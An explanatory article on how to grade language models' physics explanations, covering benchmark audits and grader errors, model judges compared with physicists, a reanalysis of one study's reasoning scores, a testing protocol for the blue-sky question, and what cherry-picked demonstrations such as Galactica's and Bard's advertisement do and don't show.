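In one of the grader errors, PHYBench's program, which compares how formulas are written, gave the model zero for a correct answer. The problem has three identical balls touching each other on a smooth surface, with a rope around them and a fourth ball resting on top. Each ball has weight P, and the question asks for the tension T in the rope. The top ball pushes each lower one outwards with a force of P/(3√2), and the two stretches of rope that meet at the lower ball pull it back with √3 · T. Setting these equal gives the model's answer, T = P/(3√6). Multiplying the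 top and bottom of that fraction by √6 gives the reference answer, T = √6P/18, and both are about 0.136P.

Some of the test questions are faulty. One is about an electron's time of flight and offers three options, but gives no distance or speed from which to calculate it. Another, about the apparent angles between stars, has a reference answer of −√2, which is impossible because the quantity is a ratio of two numbers that can't be negative. The reference solution has a mistake in its last line, and the correct value is 2 − √2, which was the model's answer.

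Two people checked 196 of the cases and gave different labels to 56, which a third review settled. In 34 of the 56, both reviewers found no model error and differed only over whether the question or the grader was at fault. In the other 22, one reviewer thought the model had made an error. Even if all 22 had been ruled model errors, the total would have been at most 34 in 250, still a small minority. The reviewers also saw an AI-generated preliminary review, which could have led both towards the same label.

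### What correction did to the scores

Ansari and colleagues then dropped or repaired the faulty questions, corrected the marking and tested the models again. The percentages below are averages over four attempts, except the original CritPt scores, which Artificial Analysis averaged over five.

| Test | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6-Sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 24.3% → 38.8% |
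| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 27.5% → 54.6% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 5.4% → 28.2% |

Both models' percentages on HLE-Physics rose because 86 questions were removed, and neither model got more questions right. GPT-5.6-Sol went from about 96 right answers (47.3% of 202) to about 91 (78.7% of 116), and Qwen3.8-27B went from about 49 to 45. Dropping faulty questions is fair, but the team looked for faults only among questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so any faulty question it had passed even once stayed in. This favours GPT-5.6-Sol over models that failed different questions.

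CMT-Benchmark is better evidence, because the experts checked all 50 questions, found faults in 30 and repaired 29 of those. Both models gained about 26 points or more on nearly the same set of problems. On CritPt, most of the rise came from a change in marking. The official answers are secret, so the experts worked out their own for 56 of the problems, and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against those with the questions unchanged. Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 CritPt problems, and one of its models scored 88.4% on the corrected set.

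A good student might make some of the remaining errors. When asked for the sum of three numbers, GPT-5.6-Sol found all three correctly in each of four attempts but then added their reciprocals instead. In a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight, it applied a rule about the centre of mass to the fragments' landing points, although the fragments could have landed at different times.

### What the audit leaves open for small models

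The smallest model whose scores the team published is probably Qwen3.8-27B, which has nearly seven times as many parameters as the upper limit for a small model. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol led it by 23 points before the correction and by 40 afterwards. The faulty questions had narrowed the gap because neither model could earn a point on them. Some of the lead, however, comes from GPT-5.6-Sol's use of software tools on these three tests, which Qwen3.8-27B took without any.

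The 5% figure for real failures does not carry over to small models, because the 250 cases were the apparent failures of a very strong model, which had answered most of the sound questions correctly. Suppose a test has 85 sound questions and 15 faulty ones that no model can pass. A strong model that gets 84 of the sound ones right has 16 apparent failures, and only one is its own fault. A small model that gets 25 right has 75 apparent failures, of which 60, or 80%, are its own fault. The faulty questions therefore exaggerate the strong model's failure rate much more than the small model's.

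School-level tests may have fewer faults than research-level ones, but the audit didn't examine ARC, MMLU or GPQA Diamond. Nor did it examine any explanations. PRISM-Physics includes a method for marking the steps of a solution, but the audit compared final answers instead. On the rope problem, a model would earn full marks for P/(3√6) whether it had balanced the forces on a ball or remembered the formula from a published solution.

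## Grading a written explanation of physics

A model explaining why the sky is blue can reach a true conclusion from two false claims. It might write that blue light has a longer wavelength than red, and that air scatters longer wavelengths more strongly. Together, these false claims imply that air scatters blue light more than red, which is true. A marker who checks only the conclusion will give full marks, but a pupil who learns the explanation will get questions about wavelength wrong.

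A model can score points on a multiple-choice test despite faulty reasoning. Scaria and colleagues found that small models often chose the option closest to the answer they had worked out, so a model that calculates 47 may still earn the point when the correct answer is 50. Some physicists design their marking to prevent this. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) gives no credit for a correct final value that a model has forced out of flawed steps, but full credit for a sound method that the marker didn't expect.

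### Whole answers and single claims

The quickest way to grade an explanation is to give it a single mark, such as "fully correct", "partly correct" or "incorrect". This lets the marker consider whether the whole answer is coherent, but two markers may disagree about what counts as "partly correct", and the mark doesn't show what went wrong. A more detailed rubric lists the points a good answer should make, and the marker checks whether each one is there.

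Claim-level grading starts from what the answer contains. FActScore, an early example from 2023, splits a text into small statements and checks each against retrieved sources, as Wang, Preiß and colleagues explain in *ReFACT* (2026). The score is the share of statements that the sources support. The made-up answer about the blue sky has five true claims, three false ones and a vague one, so it would score 56%, or 67% if the marker accepted the vague claim. But "Rayleigh scattering makes the sky blue" would score 100% on its own while explaining almost nothing. A careful marker therefore needs to check the claims for errors and use a rubric to find omissions.

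A high share of true claims can also make long explanations look safer than they are. If an explanation contains six claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Nearly half of such explanations would contain a mistake. For 90% of them to be free of mistakes, each claim would need a 98.3% chance of being right.

Errors in a real explanation usually aren't independent, because a model that reverses the wavelengths will probably also get the claims that depend on them wrong. With the same 90% accuracy per claim, the share of flawless answers could range from 40%, if no answer had more than one error, to 90%, if all the errors fell in the same tenth of the answers.

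A marker therefore has to decide whether to penalise one misunderstanding once or several times. In *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026), a method for training small models in physics, a checking program looks for the first wrong step and labels it as a misread problem, a wrong principle or a wrong calculation. Earlier errors receive larger penalties. *PRISM-Physics* maps a solution as a network of formulas that depend on one another and compares them by fixed rules. It reports that this brings the marks closer to those of human experts. However, comparing formulas can produce very inaccurate marks. On PHYBench, Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 26.5% to 90.2% after they corrected the marking and dropped 13 faulty questions.

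### Ten small models and 1,306 questions

A written explanation contains few formulas for such a program to compare, so researchers need people or a model judge to read it. In 2025, Scaria and colleagues used a model judge to grade ten models with between 0.6 billion and about 4 billion parameters. The 1,306 questions came from exercises in an OpenStax high-school physics textbook. About a third dealt with mechanics and an eighth with optics, which includes the colour of the sky. Each model had to give its reasoning as well as an answer.

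The judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For a multiple-choice question, it received the options, the correct choice, the textbook's reasoning and the model's response. It marked the answer right or wrong, scored the reasoning as fully correct (2 points), partly correct (1) or incorrect (0), and marked any calculation separately. For open-ended questions, its instructions were to accept valid alternative approaches.

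The researchers checked the judge's grades by hand on about 185 randomly selected questions, but their description of the check doesn't include an agreement rate. If they had found no mistakes, the judge's overall error rate would probably be under 2%. The sample also averages only 18 or 19 questions per model, too few to tell whether the judge graded some models more harshly than others.

Qwen 3 1.7B did best, with 84.7% of its answers right, but according to the paper only 38.3% of its responses had fully correct reasoning. The other models showed a similar gap, and Scaria and colleagues concluded that small models often rely on recognising patterns. Most of the models did relatively well on thermodynamics and worse on optics and modern physics. Writing the formulas in plain text instead of typesetting code made almost no difference.

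### Scores that can't all be right

The paper also reports a weighted score that gives half credit for partly correct reasoning:

weighted score = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n) / 2n × 100%

Here w is the number of points for each response (0, 1 or 2) and n is the number of questions. If a share F of the responses is fully correct, the weighted score is highest when all the others are partly correct, which gives F + (100% − F)/2. For Qwen 3 1.7B, this maximum is 38.3% + 61.7%/2, or 69.1%, but the paper reports 85.0%.

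| Model | Right answers | Fully correct reasoning (reported) | Highest possible weighted score | Weighted score (reported) | Fully correct, if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 66.9% | 25.5% | 62.7% | 65.9% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.8% | 9.7% | 54.8% | 37.2% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.7% | 10.4% | 55.2% | 38.5% | 20.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.8% | 22.8% | 61.4% | 62.0% | 45.6% |
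| Qwen 2.5 Distil 1.5B | 69.6% | 23.4% | 61.7% | 67.3% | 46.8% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 84.7% | 38.3% | 69.1% | 85.0% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7% | 24.9% | 62.4% | 64.6% | 49.7% |
| Phi 4 Mini 3.8B | 50.6% | 11.2% | 55.6% | 45.9% | 22.4% |
| Phi 4 Mini Reasoning 3.8B | 77.2% | 30.5% | 65.2% | 78.6% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 71.7% | 28.0% | 64.0% | 70.6% | 56.0% |

Seven of the ten rows are impossible because their weighted scores exceed the maximum. The exceptions are Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and the ordinary Phi 4 Mini. Scaria and colleagues note the large gap between Qwen 3 1.7B's two reasoning scores, but they take it as a sign that many right answers rest on flawed reasoning.

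Doubling the "fully correct" column makes all ten rows possible. The most likely cause is that someone divided the number of fully correct responses by 2n, as in the weighted formula, instead of by n.

The decimals support this explanation. Qwen 3 1.7B's reported 38.25% would be 499.5 of the 1,306 questions; 499 would give 38.21%, and 500 would give 38.28%. Six of the ten figures in the column correspond to counts halfway between whole numbers. If the divisor is 2,612, twice 1,306, all ten match a whole number of questions to the second decimal place (999 for Qwen 3 1.7B).

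The paper's breakdown by question type also fits an overall figure of 76.5% better than one of 38%. Qwen 3 1.7B gave fully correct reasoning on 88% of the questions that only required remembering something and on 36% of those that required creating something, and the paper describes a decline between these extremes. For the overall figure to be 38%, the types in between would have to average about 27%, which is lower than the score on the hardest type. For it to be 76.5%, they would have to average about 75%.

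The weighted column includes half credit, because Gemma 3 1B's 37.17% comes to 485.5 questions, and half a question can only come from half credit. The column therefore can't be the share of responses with at least partly correct reasoning, a reading that would have removed the conflict with the reported 38%. The doubling is still an inference, but it explains the impossible rows, the half questions and the breakdown by type.

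With the doubled figures, the gap between right answers and fully correct reasoning shrinks from 46 points to about 8 for Qwen 3 1.7B, but is still 16 to 28 points for the other nine models. Extra training in reasoning would have raised Phi 4 Mini's rate of fully correct reasoning from 22% to 61%, rather than from 11% to 30%. Up to 79% of the reasoning version's right answers could have had sound reasoning behind them, instead of 39%.

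Scaria and colleagues have since rebuilt the study around 3,162 questions and a rubric that marks each stage of a solution. The new abstract doesn't mention the old figures and reports that 75% to 98% of solutions with the right final answer, depending on the model, contain at least one reasoning error. By the doubled figures in the first version, the share for Qwen 3 1.7B was only 10% to 28%.

Both results could be correct, because checking every stage of a solution for errors is much stricter than giving it one overall mark. If a solution has six stages and a model gets each one right 79% of the time, about 75% of its solutions will contain an error. According to the new abstract, weaker models fail mainly when they interpret or set up a problem, while stronger ones often fail when they carry out the solution. For a pupil who wants to understand the physics, a slip in carrying out a sound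 plan is usually less harmful than a wrong plan.

### How model judges compare with physicists

A model judge can give the right average mark and still rank the answers wrongly. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) give the example of five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 marks in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. A judge that awarded the same marks in reverse order would match the human average and spread but rank the best essay last. They therefore also measured Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if two markers put the answers in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

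A team at Durham University had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark work that people had already marked. The rank correlation (ρ) between the models' marks and the human marks was above 0.6 on 771 university exam answers and 1,151 shorter answers to school and textbook questions, but close to zero on 55 essays. With that many essays, a measured ρ of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.27 to 0.27, which rules out strong agreement. Giving the models examples of marked essays brought their average mark close to the human average but did not improve how they ranked the essays.

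Like a short exam answer, an explanation of why the sky is blue has to make a few specific points, but like an essay, it has no final value to check. The result for short answers is probably the better guide if the judge has a list of those points. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all of the answers in that part of the study, and a small model's mistakes may be harder or easier to spot.

Human markers don't always agree either. Three people marked each of the 1,151 shorter answers, most of which were worth only one or two marks, and all three agreed on 77%. In *PhysElite* (2026), a test with olympiad-level problems, two experts scoring the reasoning in physics solutions had an agreement rate of 0.95, compared with 0.81 to 0.87 for pairs of model judges. For modern physics, the judges' average score differed from the human score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one thermodynamics problem,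 the judges and the expert all accepted the final answer but disagreed about the reasoning. The expert gave full marks because the formula follows from integrating dQ/T (heat over temperature) along a reversible path and can be applied using the initial and final states.

Judges seem to do better with a checklist. *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning outside physics, had experts write the criteria and then compared how models and experts applied them to the same responses. It measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance. κ was 0.59 between two experts, about 0.60 between the experts and either GPT-4.1 or o4-mini, and 0.54 between the experts and Claude Haiku 4.5. But more detailed criteria don't always help. Yeadon and colleagues cite a study of a thermodynamics exam taken by 252 students, in which a finer rubric made the AI marking less accurate.

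Judges also grade against the reference answer they are given, even if it is wrong. In the Durham study, official solutions made the marks more accurate and deliberately false ones made them less accurate, although the ranking of the answers stayed roughly the same. If the reference answer for the blue sky had "longer" in place of "shorter", a judge might mark down every model that got it right.

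A confident tone may sway a judge too. Gudibande and colleagues studied models trained to imitate ChatGPT, which sounded confident but were less accurate, and found that GPT-4's ratings of them followed the same trends as crowd workers' ratings. That judge dates from 2023, and newer ones may be less easily swayed. Length is another risk, because a long answer is more likely to mention the points on a checklist, and a judge looking for those points may miss a false sentence between them. A tester can measure both effects by taking answers a physicist has already marked, deleting every "perhaps" or adding a few true but irrelevant sentences, and checking whether the judge's marks change.

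### Finding one wrong word

To grade the made-up answer about the sky, a judge has to notice that "longer" should be "shorter". Wang and colleagues built ReFACT, presented at the language-technology conference EACL in 2026, to test this kind of skill. They took highly rated answers from a strictly moderated science forum on Reddit and had a language model either reverse a statement or swap a term, such as "RNA" for "DNA". Human annotators kept the altered answers that were plausible but false, which left 1,001 pairs of original and altered answers, 527 with a reversed statement and 474 with a swapped term.

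Without a reference answer, nine models then tried to tell whether an answer contained an error, locate the error and, if a term had been swapped, restore the original. The table shows five of the models. Guessing would score 50% in the first column of scores.

| Model | Detects whether there is an error | Locates a swapped term | Restores the original term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51% | 10% | 0% |
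| Gemma 3 4B | 58% | 38% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 46% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 13% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 47% | 28% |

Llama 3.3 70B caught 90% of the altered answers but flagged more than half of the originals. When models pointed to the wrong place for a swapped term, 61% of their choices were unrelated to the actual error, and many were prominent technical terms or scientific phrases. A model that errs this way might object to "Rayleigh scattering" in the sky answer and accept "longer".

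Wang and colleagues found that models were generally less accurate when they saw the two versions side by side, even though only one contained the planted error. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 67% to 60%, and five other models also became less accurate, but three improved. Asking the models to reason step by step before judging a single answer didn't help most of them either.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and a current frontier model would probably do better. Scoring in the last column was also strict, because only the exact original wording counted as a correction. But the smallest models performed at chance, so it would be unwise to have a small model grade its own explanation or another small model's.

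### Questions that a recited answer won't fit

A model that writes a correct paragraph about the sky may be able to use the explanation, or may have memorised it. One way to investigate is to reword the questions. Scaria and colleagues moved 393 of theirs to settings in Asia, Africa, South America and Australia. A question about how many 10-ohm resistors in series make 80 ohms became one about a sound system for a community gathering in Lagos. Qwen 3 1.7B's answer accuracy barely changed, from 87.5% to between 86.6% and 87.6%, while Gemma 3 1B's fell from 33% to about 30%.

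This is good evidence that the stronger model hadn't just memorised the wording. But the resistors kept their values and the answer was still eight, so a model that had memorised the solution could also pass. Changing the numbers or adding an irrelevant detail is a harder test. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which one such change to arithmetic problems cut accuracy by more than 60 points.

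Follow-up questions test whether the model can use the rule it has just stated. After asking why the sky is blue, a tester can ask about sunsets, the sky from a high mountain (darker, because there is less air above to scatter light) and the sky on a planet with no air. The green sky question adds a false premise. A model could have memorised a good answer to any one of these questions, but it's less likely to have memorised consistent answers to all of them.

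Physics teachers use a similar tool called a concept inventory, a multiple-choice test whose wrong options are common misconceptions. Yeadon and colleagues cite evidence that models that can also read images now outscore the average undergraduate who has taken the course. Scores are harder to interpret for models than for students, because a model may have seen the questions in training. Like other multiple-choice tests, concept inventories also measure recognition rather than explanation.

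Zhang went further by testing models on invented laws of physics. In one world, force is proportional to velocity (F = mv) instead of acceleration (F = ma), so a block moves at full speed the instant someone pulls it and stops the instant they let go. Zhang gave 12 everyday observations from this world to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without stating the rule, and banned words such as "mass" and "acceleration". Each model had to work out the rules, restate them precisely and predict what would happen in new situations. To pass a run, it also had to present its rules as a compact, well-organised set.

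The models passed six of 15 runs, and would have passed nine if organisation hadn't counted. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five of its runs but failed three because its rules were repetitive or disorganised. Claude failed two when it restated its rules, and Gemini passed only once because it kept going back to F = ma.

In Zhang's hardest world, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second, and no run passed. The models made 60 numerical predictions and got the direction of change right every time, but they got the size wrong in 23, typically because they had used a relation from ordinary physics.

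A model can fail a test like this and still know real physics. Gemini had to know F = ma to slip back to it. In a third world, based on Aristotle's mechanics, Claude lost credit for writing that it would not assume "the feather falls just like the iron ball", which is what really happens in a vacuum. These failures suggest that a model has trouble setting aside what it has learned, but the results with the disorganised rules don't suggest even that. Zhang tested only frontier models, and a small model might fail simply because it used a banned word.

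An easier version works better for questions about the sky's colour, because it gives the model the false rule and asks only for the consequences: "Suppose air scattered red light much more strongly than blue. What colour would the midday sky be, and what colour would the setting Sun be?" The sky would be reddish and the setting Sun bluish. A model that replies with the usual paragraph about blue light has not answered the question, though it may still be able to explain why the real sky is blue.

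### A protocol for the sky question

A tester should first fix the model version and settings, and write a reference answer for a physicist to check. The rubric below lists the points to look for, with examples of acceptable wording and errors to mark as false.

| Point | Accept | Mark as false |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight contains all the visible colours | "White light is a mixture" | "Sunlight is mostly blue" |
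| Air scatters blue light more than red | "Air bounces blue light around more" | "Air absorbs blue light and glows" |
| Blue light has a shorter wavelength than red | "Blue light has a higher frequency" | "Blue light has a longer wavelength" |
| Scattered light reaches us from the whole sky | "Blue comes from every direction" | "The sky reflects the sea" |

An answer for a young child can leave out the wavelength, so the marker should count missing points separately from false ones. The marker splits each answer into claims and labels each claim true, false, irrelevant or vague, even if the rubric didn't anticipate it.

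The tester also has to decide how to divide the samples between different wordings and repeats of the same wording. Answers to the same wording tend to resemble one another, so they provide less information than their number suggests. A standard formula for the effective number of answers is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number of answers per wording and r is the correlation between answers to the same wording. Suppose r is 0.3, the tester collects 200 answers and half of them contain an error. With 10 wordings and 20 answers to each, n_eff is about 30 and the margin of error is 18 percentage points either way. With 40 wordings and 5 answers to each, n_eff is about 91 and the margin falls to 10 points. More wordings are therefore usually better than more repeats, as long as someone checks that the wordings all ask the same thing.

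A strong model can do the first round of marking if it is given the rubric and the reference answer, but not the name of the model that wrote each answer. It should quote the words that contain each error it reports, so that a simple program can check that the quotation appears in the answer. Zhang found this check necessary when a judge model reported banned words that didn't appear in the text. The tester can also include a few correct answers with "shorter" changed to "longer" to test whether the judge detects the error.

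The model that wrote the answers shouldn't check them. In Zhang's three worlds, models reviewing their own work reported no errors in 22 of the 30 runs that contained an error. A tester also shouldn't assume that a judge that did well on one task will do well on the next. When Zhang's two judges disagreed, a human auditor sided with Claude in 10 of 12 cases for the F = mv world, but with the OpenAI judge in 14 of 17 for Aristotle's mechanics.

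Physicists should therefore check a sample of the answers the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose the judge flags 80 of the 200 answers and passes 120, and two physicists examine 40 from each group. They confirm an error in 30 of the flagged answers, and in 4 of the passed answers they find an error the judge missed. The estimated number of answers with an error is then 80 × 30/40 + 120 × 4/40 = 72, or 36%, compared with 40% by the judge's flags alone.

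The tester should publish that percentage with the average number of false claims per answer and the share of answers that make all the required points. The sunset and green-sky questions need their own scores. It would also help to report how often the model correctly explains both the blue sky and the red sunset in the same conversation.

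## What a demonstration shows and what readers notice

People usually see a demonstration of a model, such as a screenshot of one good reply, a short video in an advertisement, or a chat window that anyone can try. Few ever see an error rate based on 200 marked answers. A demonstration is a small sample of a model's answers, and how much it shows depends on how the sample was chosen.

### Picking the answer and picking the question

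Suppose one in five of a model's explanations of the blue sky is good. Someone who asks once and posts the reply has a 20% chance of posting a good explanation. Someone who asks ten times and posts the best reply has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰), assuming that each try is independent. The table gives the same calculation for other models.

| Share of answers that are good | At least one good answer in 10 tries | In 100 tries |
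|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A reader who sees a screenshot of one correct answer, with no sign of how it was chosen, might want to know whether the model is right 20% or 90% of the time. If the answer was picked at random, the better model was 4.5 times as likely to produce it (0.9/0.2). If it was picked as the best of ten, the better model was only about 1.1 times as likely, because either model would nearly always get at least one of the ten right.

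Ross Taylor, who led the work on Meta's science model Galactica, said in Lambert's *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the model solved about 48% of a set of arithmetic word problems in one try, but reached the right answer to 98% of them at least once in 100 tries. His point was that the model could often solve a problem without doing so reliably. A promoter could therefore have shown a correct solution to almost every problem, but would have needed an answer key to pick out the correct ones, which a pupil doesn't have.

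Choosing the question can matter as much as choosing the answer. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, put 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory, a standard test of basic mechanics, to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 100 times each. The model was right 76% of the time overall, but that average hides large differences between questions. It got 11 of them right on every try and three wrong on every try. A promoter who chose one of the 11 could repeat the demonstration live all day, while a critic who chose one of the three could record 100 failures in a row. (The questions were screenshots and the model could reply only with a letter, so 76% may understate what it can do.)

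Even a fair sample has to be large enough to rule out a low error rate. If a model's error rate is e, the chance that it gets 20 independent questions right in a row is (1 − e)²⁰. That chance is 5% when e is about 14%, so 20 correct answers in a row rule out only error rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. It takes 59 correct answers in a row to rule out an error rate above 5%, and 299 to rule out one above 1%.

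A single blunder is equally weak evidence of how often a model fails. If 1,000 people each ask one question of a model that is right 99% of the time, about ten will get a wrong answer, and the funniest of the ten may be the only one anybody shares. That blunder shows that the model can make mistakes, but it is compatible with almost any error rate above zero.

### Galactica

Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica in November 2022 and took it down about three days later, on 17 November. The company had promoted the model as able to summarise academic literature, solve maths problems, write scientific code and generate encyclopedia articles, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). The largest version had 120 billion parameters, 30 times the upper limit for a small model.

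In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) described a language model trained on a collection of 106 billion tokens, most of them from 48 million scientific papers. They proposed language models as "a new interface for science" that could one day replace search engines. Their test results gave this idea some support. For example, Galactica scored 68.2% on a test of recalling equations, compared with 49.0% for the latest GPT-3.

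They also acknowledged that a model may blend pieces of information when it stores them in its parameters. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, the largest Galactica model got only 26% right, though a rival model with 175 billion parameters got 21%. They listed verification as future work, arguing that language models need some way to assure users that their output is factual and that developing one is "critical for production applications".

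Scientists who tried the demonstration soon found false output. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tested it and wrote that "in all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative", as Vice reported in *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. Some of the text cited papers that didn't exist and credited them to real researchers. Others noticed that the demonstration's filter returned nothing for queries such as "AIDS" and "racism". Carl Bergstrom, a biologist, objected mainly to how Meta had presented the model. He complained in a post, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Galactica*, that it "pretends to be a portal to knowledge".

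Meta said it had paused the demonstration and left the models available to researchers. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, said it was no longer possible to "have some fun by casually misusing it". When critics warned of misinformation, LeCun replied that it was the job of academics and journalists to avoid getting fooled, according to The Next Web's *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean*. That reply doesn't address pupils, who are still learning the subject.

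Taylor defended the release more fully in a November 2023 statement, which Willison (2023) reproduced. Taylor said the team had only eight people, was overstretched, and had released the demonstration of a base model "without checks", partly to learn what scientific questions people would ask. The page carried four disclaimers about hallucinations, and the team had assumed that people would judge the model with these in mind. Taylor complained that journalists had instead tried it on topics outside its domain, but conceded that "we should have known better".

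Taylor told Lambert that the criticism was "obviously overblown". Taylor also said the team had raised the sampling temperature to 0.7 for the demonstration, which improved the general text but made the citations less accurate. If so, the invented references that users saw are poor evidence of how well the model could cite at a lower temperature, and the paper's good citation results were a poor guide to what users of the demonstration would get.

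Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica was a research project and that people had wrongly expected a product. She also said that its scientific training text made it hallucinate less than other models of the time. She may be right, and the TruthfulQA scores slightly support her claim, but a multiple-choice test doesn't measure how often a model invents references. Even if Galactica hallucinated less than its rivals, it could still have done so too often for scientists to rely on it.

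The complaint that the questions were unsuitable is fair for some of the absurd prompts that circulated, but less convincing for requests for scientific articles with references, because Meta had advertised that use. Neither side published an error rate. Black and everyone else who posted examples had chosen their own prompts, and people who found nothing wrong had less reason to post.

The tests were also hard to repeat afterwards. The blogger behind AI Weirdness missed the three days when Meta's demo was online, used a smaller Galactica model on another site, and couldn't be sure that it was as good as the one Meta had shown.

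Public reaction doesn't measure a model's error rate either. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after Galactica's withdrawal. ChatGPT also hallucinated, as OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, yet it had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. The difference in reception probably had more to do with what people expected and how they could use each model than with how often each was wrong.

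### The Bard advertisement

Google introduced its chatbot Bard, which ran on its large model LaMDA, on 6 February 2023. A short animation showed someone asking which discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell their nine-year-old about. Among other things, Bard wrongly answered that the telescope had taken the "very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system". The Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004, and astronomers confirmed in 2005 that it showed a planet, according to Bove (2023) in *A robot's $100 billion error*. The Webb telescope didn't launch until 2021.

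Astronomers corrected the claim in replies to Google's post. One reply, reprinted in Windows Central's *Google fumbles Bard AI with a glaring error*, cited the 2004 paper. Another astronomer, Chris Harrison, asked why Google hadn't checked the example before sharing it. Reuters was the first news outlet to report the mistake, just before a Google presentation on 8 February.

Bard's answer would have been true if it had said that the Webb telescope took "its first picture of an exoplanet" (a planet outside the solar system) instead of "the first picture". Webb did take its own first picture of one in 2022, and IFLScience's *Google's Rival to ChatGPT Makes Embarrassing JWST Error* suggested that headlines about that picture had led to the error. The mistake resembles the one that swaps "longer" for "shorter" in an explanation of the blue sky, because changing a few words makes a true statement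 false. The answer's tone gave no sign of the error. According to OPB's *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (2023), it ended with a remark to the parent that these discoveries could "spark a child's imagination".

Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that Wednesday, and its shares fell by as much as 9%. Coulter and Bensinger (2023), in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, attributed the fall to both the wrong answer and a presentation that disappointed investors already worried about competition from Microsoft. Headlines often gave the wrong answer as the only cause. A Google spokesperson said the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, which the company was starting that week with a group of outside testers.

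We can learn almost nothing from one false statement about how often Bard was wrong, but it is good evidence about how Google prepared the advertisement. Google could have used any answer, and it would presumably have removed the false claim if anyone had checked this one against a reliable source. The people who approved the answer probably judged it by how it read, as a parent or child would. Choosing answers this way filters out clumsy ones but not fluent ones that are false.

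### Whether a warning travels with the answer

Karpathy was more open and warned nanochat's users about hallucinations. Anyone who read those warnings and then got a wrong answer about the sky could not reasonably claim to have been misled.

The project's warnings are in its README, but the answers often appear elsewhere. A screenshot of a good paragraph about Rayleigh scattering leaves out the warnings. Other details have already been lost in the same way. Hackaday, for instance, mixed up the $100 and $800 models.

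Galactica provides the nearest real test. Its page had four disclaimers, but by Pineau's account many visitors still came away expecting a tool that could help write their papers. We can't tell whether the disclaimers had any effect, because nobody ran the demonstration without them. A cleaner experiment would show people the same nanochat answer in three forms and ask how likely it was to be right: with a warning above the chat window, with a warning in the answer's first sentence, and cropped to leave out any warning. A warning in the answer itself may be kept when someone copies the text.

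### Claims about phones and classrooms

Companies now promote language models for phones by citing figures that outsiders can partly check. *PrismML fits 27B model on iPhone* reports that compressed models use up to 14 times less memory than conventional versions and write up to eight times faster, but lose a few percentage points of overall performance, "particularly in factual recall".

The memory figure is plausible but implies severe compression. If the conventional version stores each of its 27 billion parameters in 16 bits, it needs 54 gigabytes. A fourteenth of that is 3.9 gigabytes, or little more than one bit per parameter. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, even 4 bits per parameter reduced how much knowledge a model could store, so one would expect a loss in factual recall. A video of such a model chatting on a phone would show its speed but not that loss.

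Artificial Analysis tests the compressed versions of models that phones run. It warns that its scores can differ from those of the same model elsewhere, and that results make sense only for an exact combination of model, compression and software settings. Its checks aren't completely independent of the industry, because Liquid AI, which sells small models, developed and ran the speed tests. Artificial Analysis ran the ability tests itself.

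An accurate score can also give an incomplete picture. MiniCPM5-2B, for instance, did very well on GPQA Diamond but could answer few obscure factual questions. A school that saw only the GPQA result could easily conclude that the model knows a lot, when its strength is reasoning.

Buyers of educational software often have less evidence to judge by. *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* (Apfel, 2026) describes a review of ten vendors that had added AI features to teaching materials for American schools. Only one offered third-party evidence that the features improved learning. EdReports, the organisation behind the review, also noted that vendors change the AI in their products without any visible sign, so a school that tried a product in September may be using different AI by spring.

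### How well people judge an explanation

A badly chosen demonstration would do less harm if readers could spot the errors. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Irvine, tested this with 301 American adults in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

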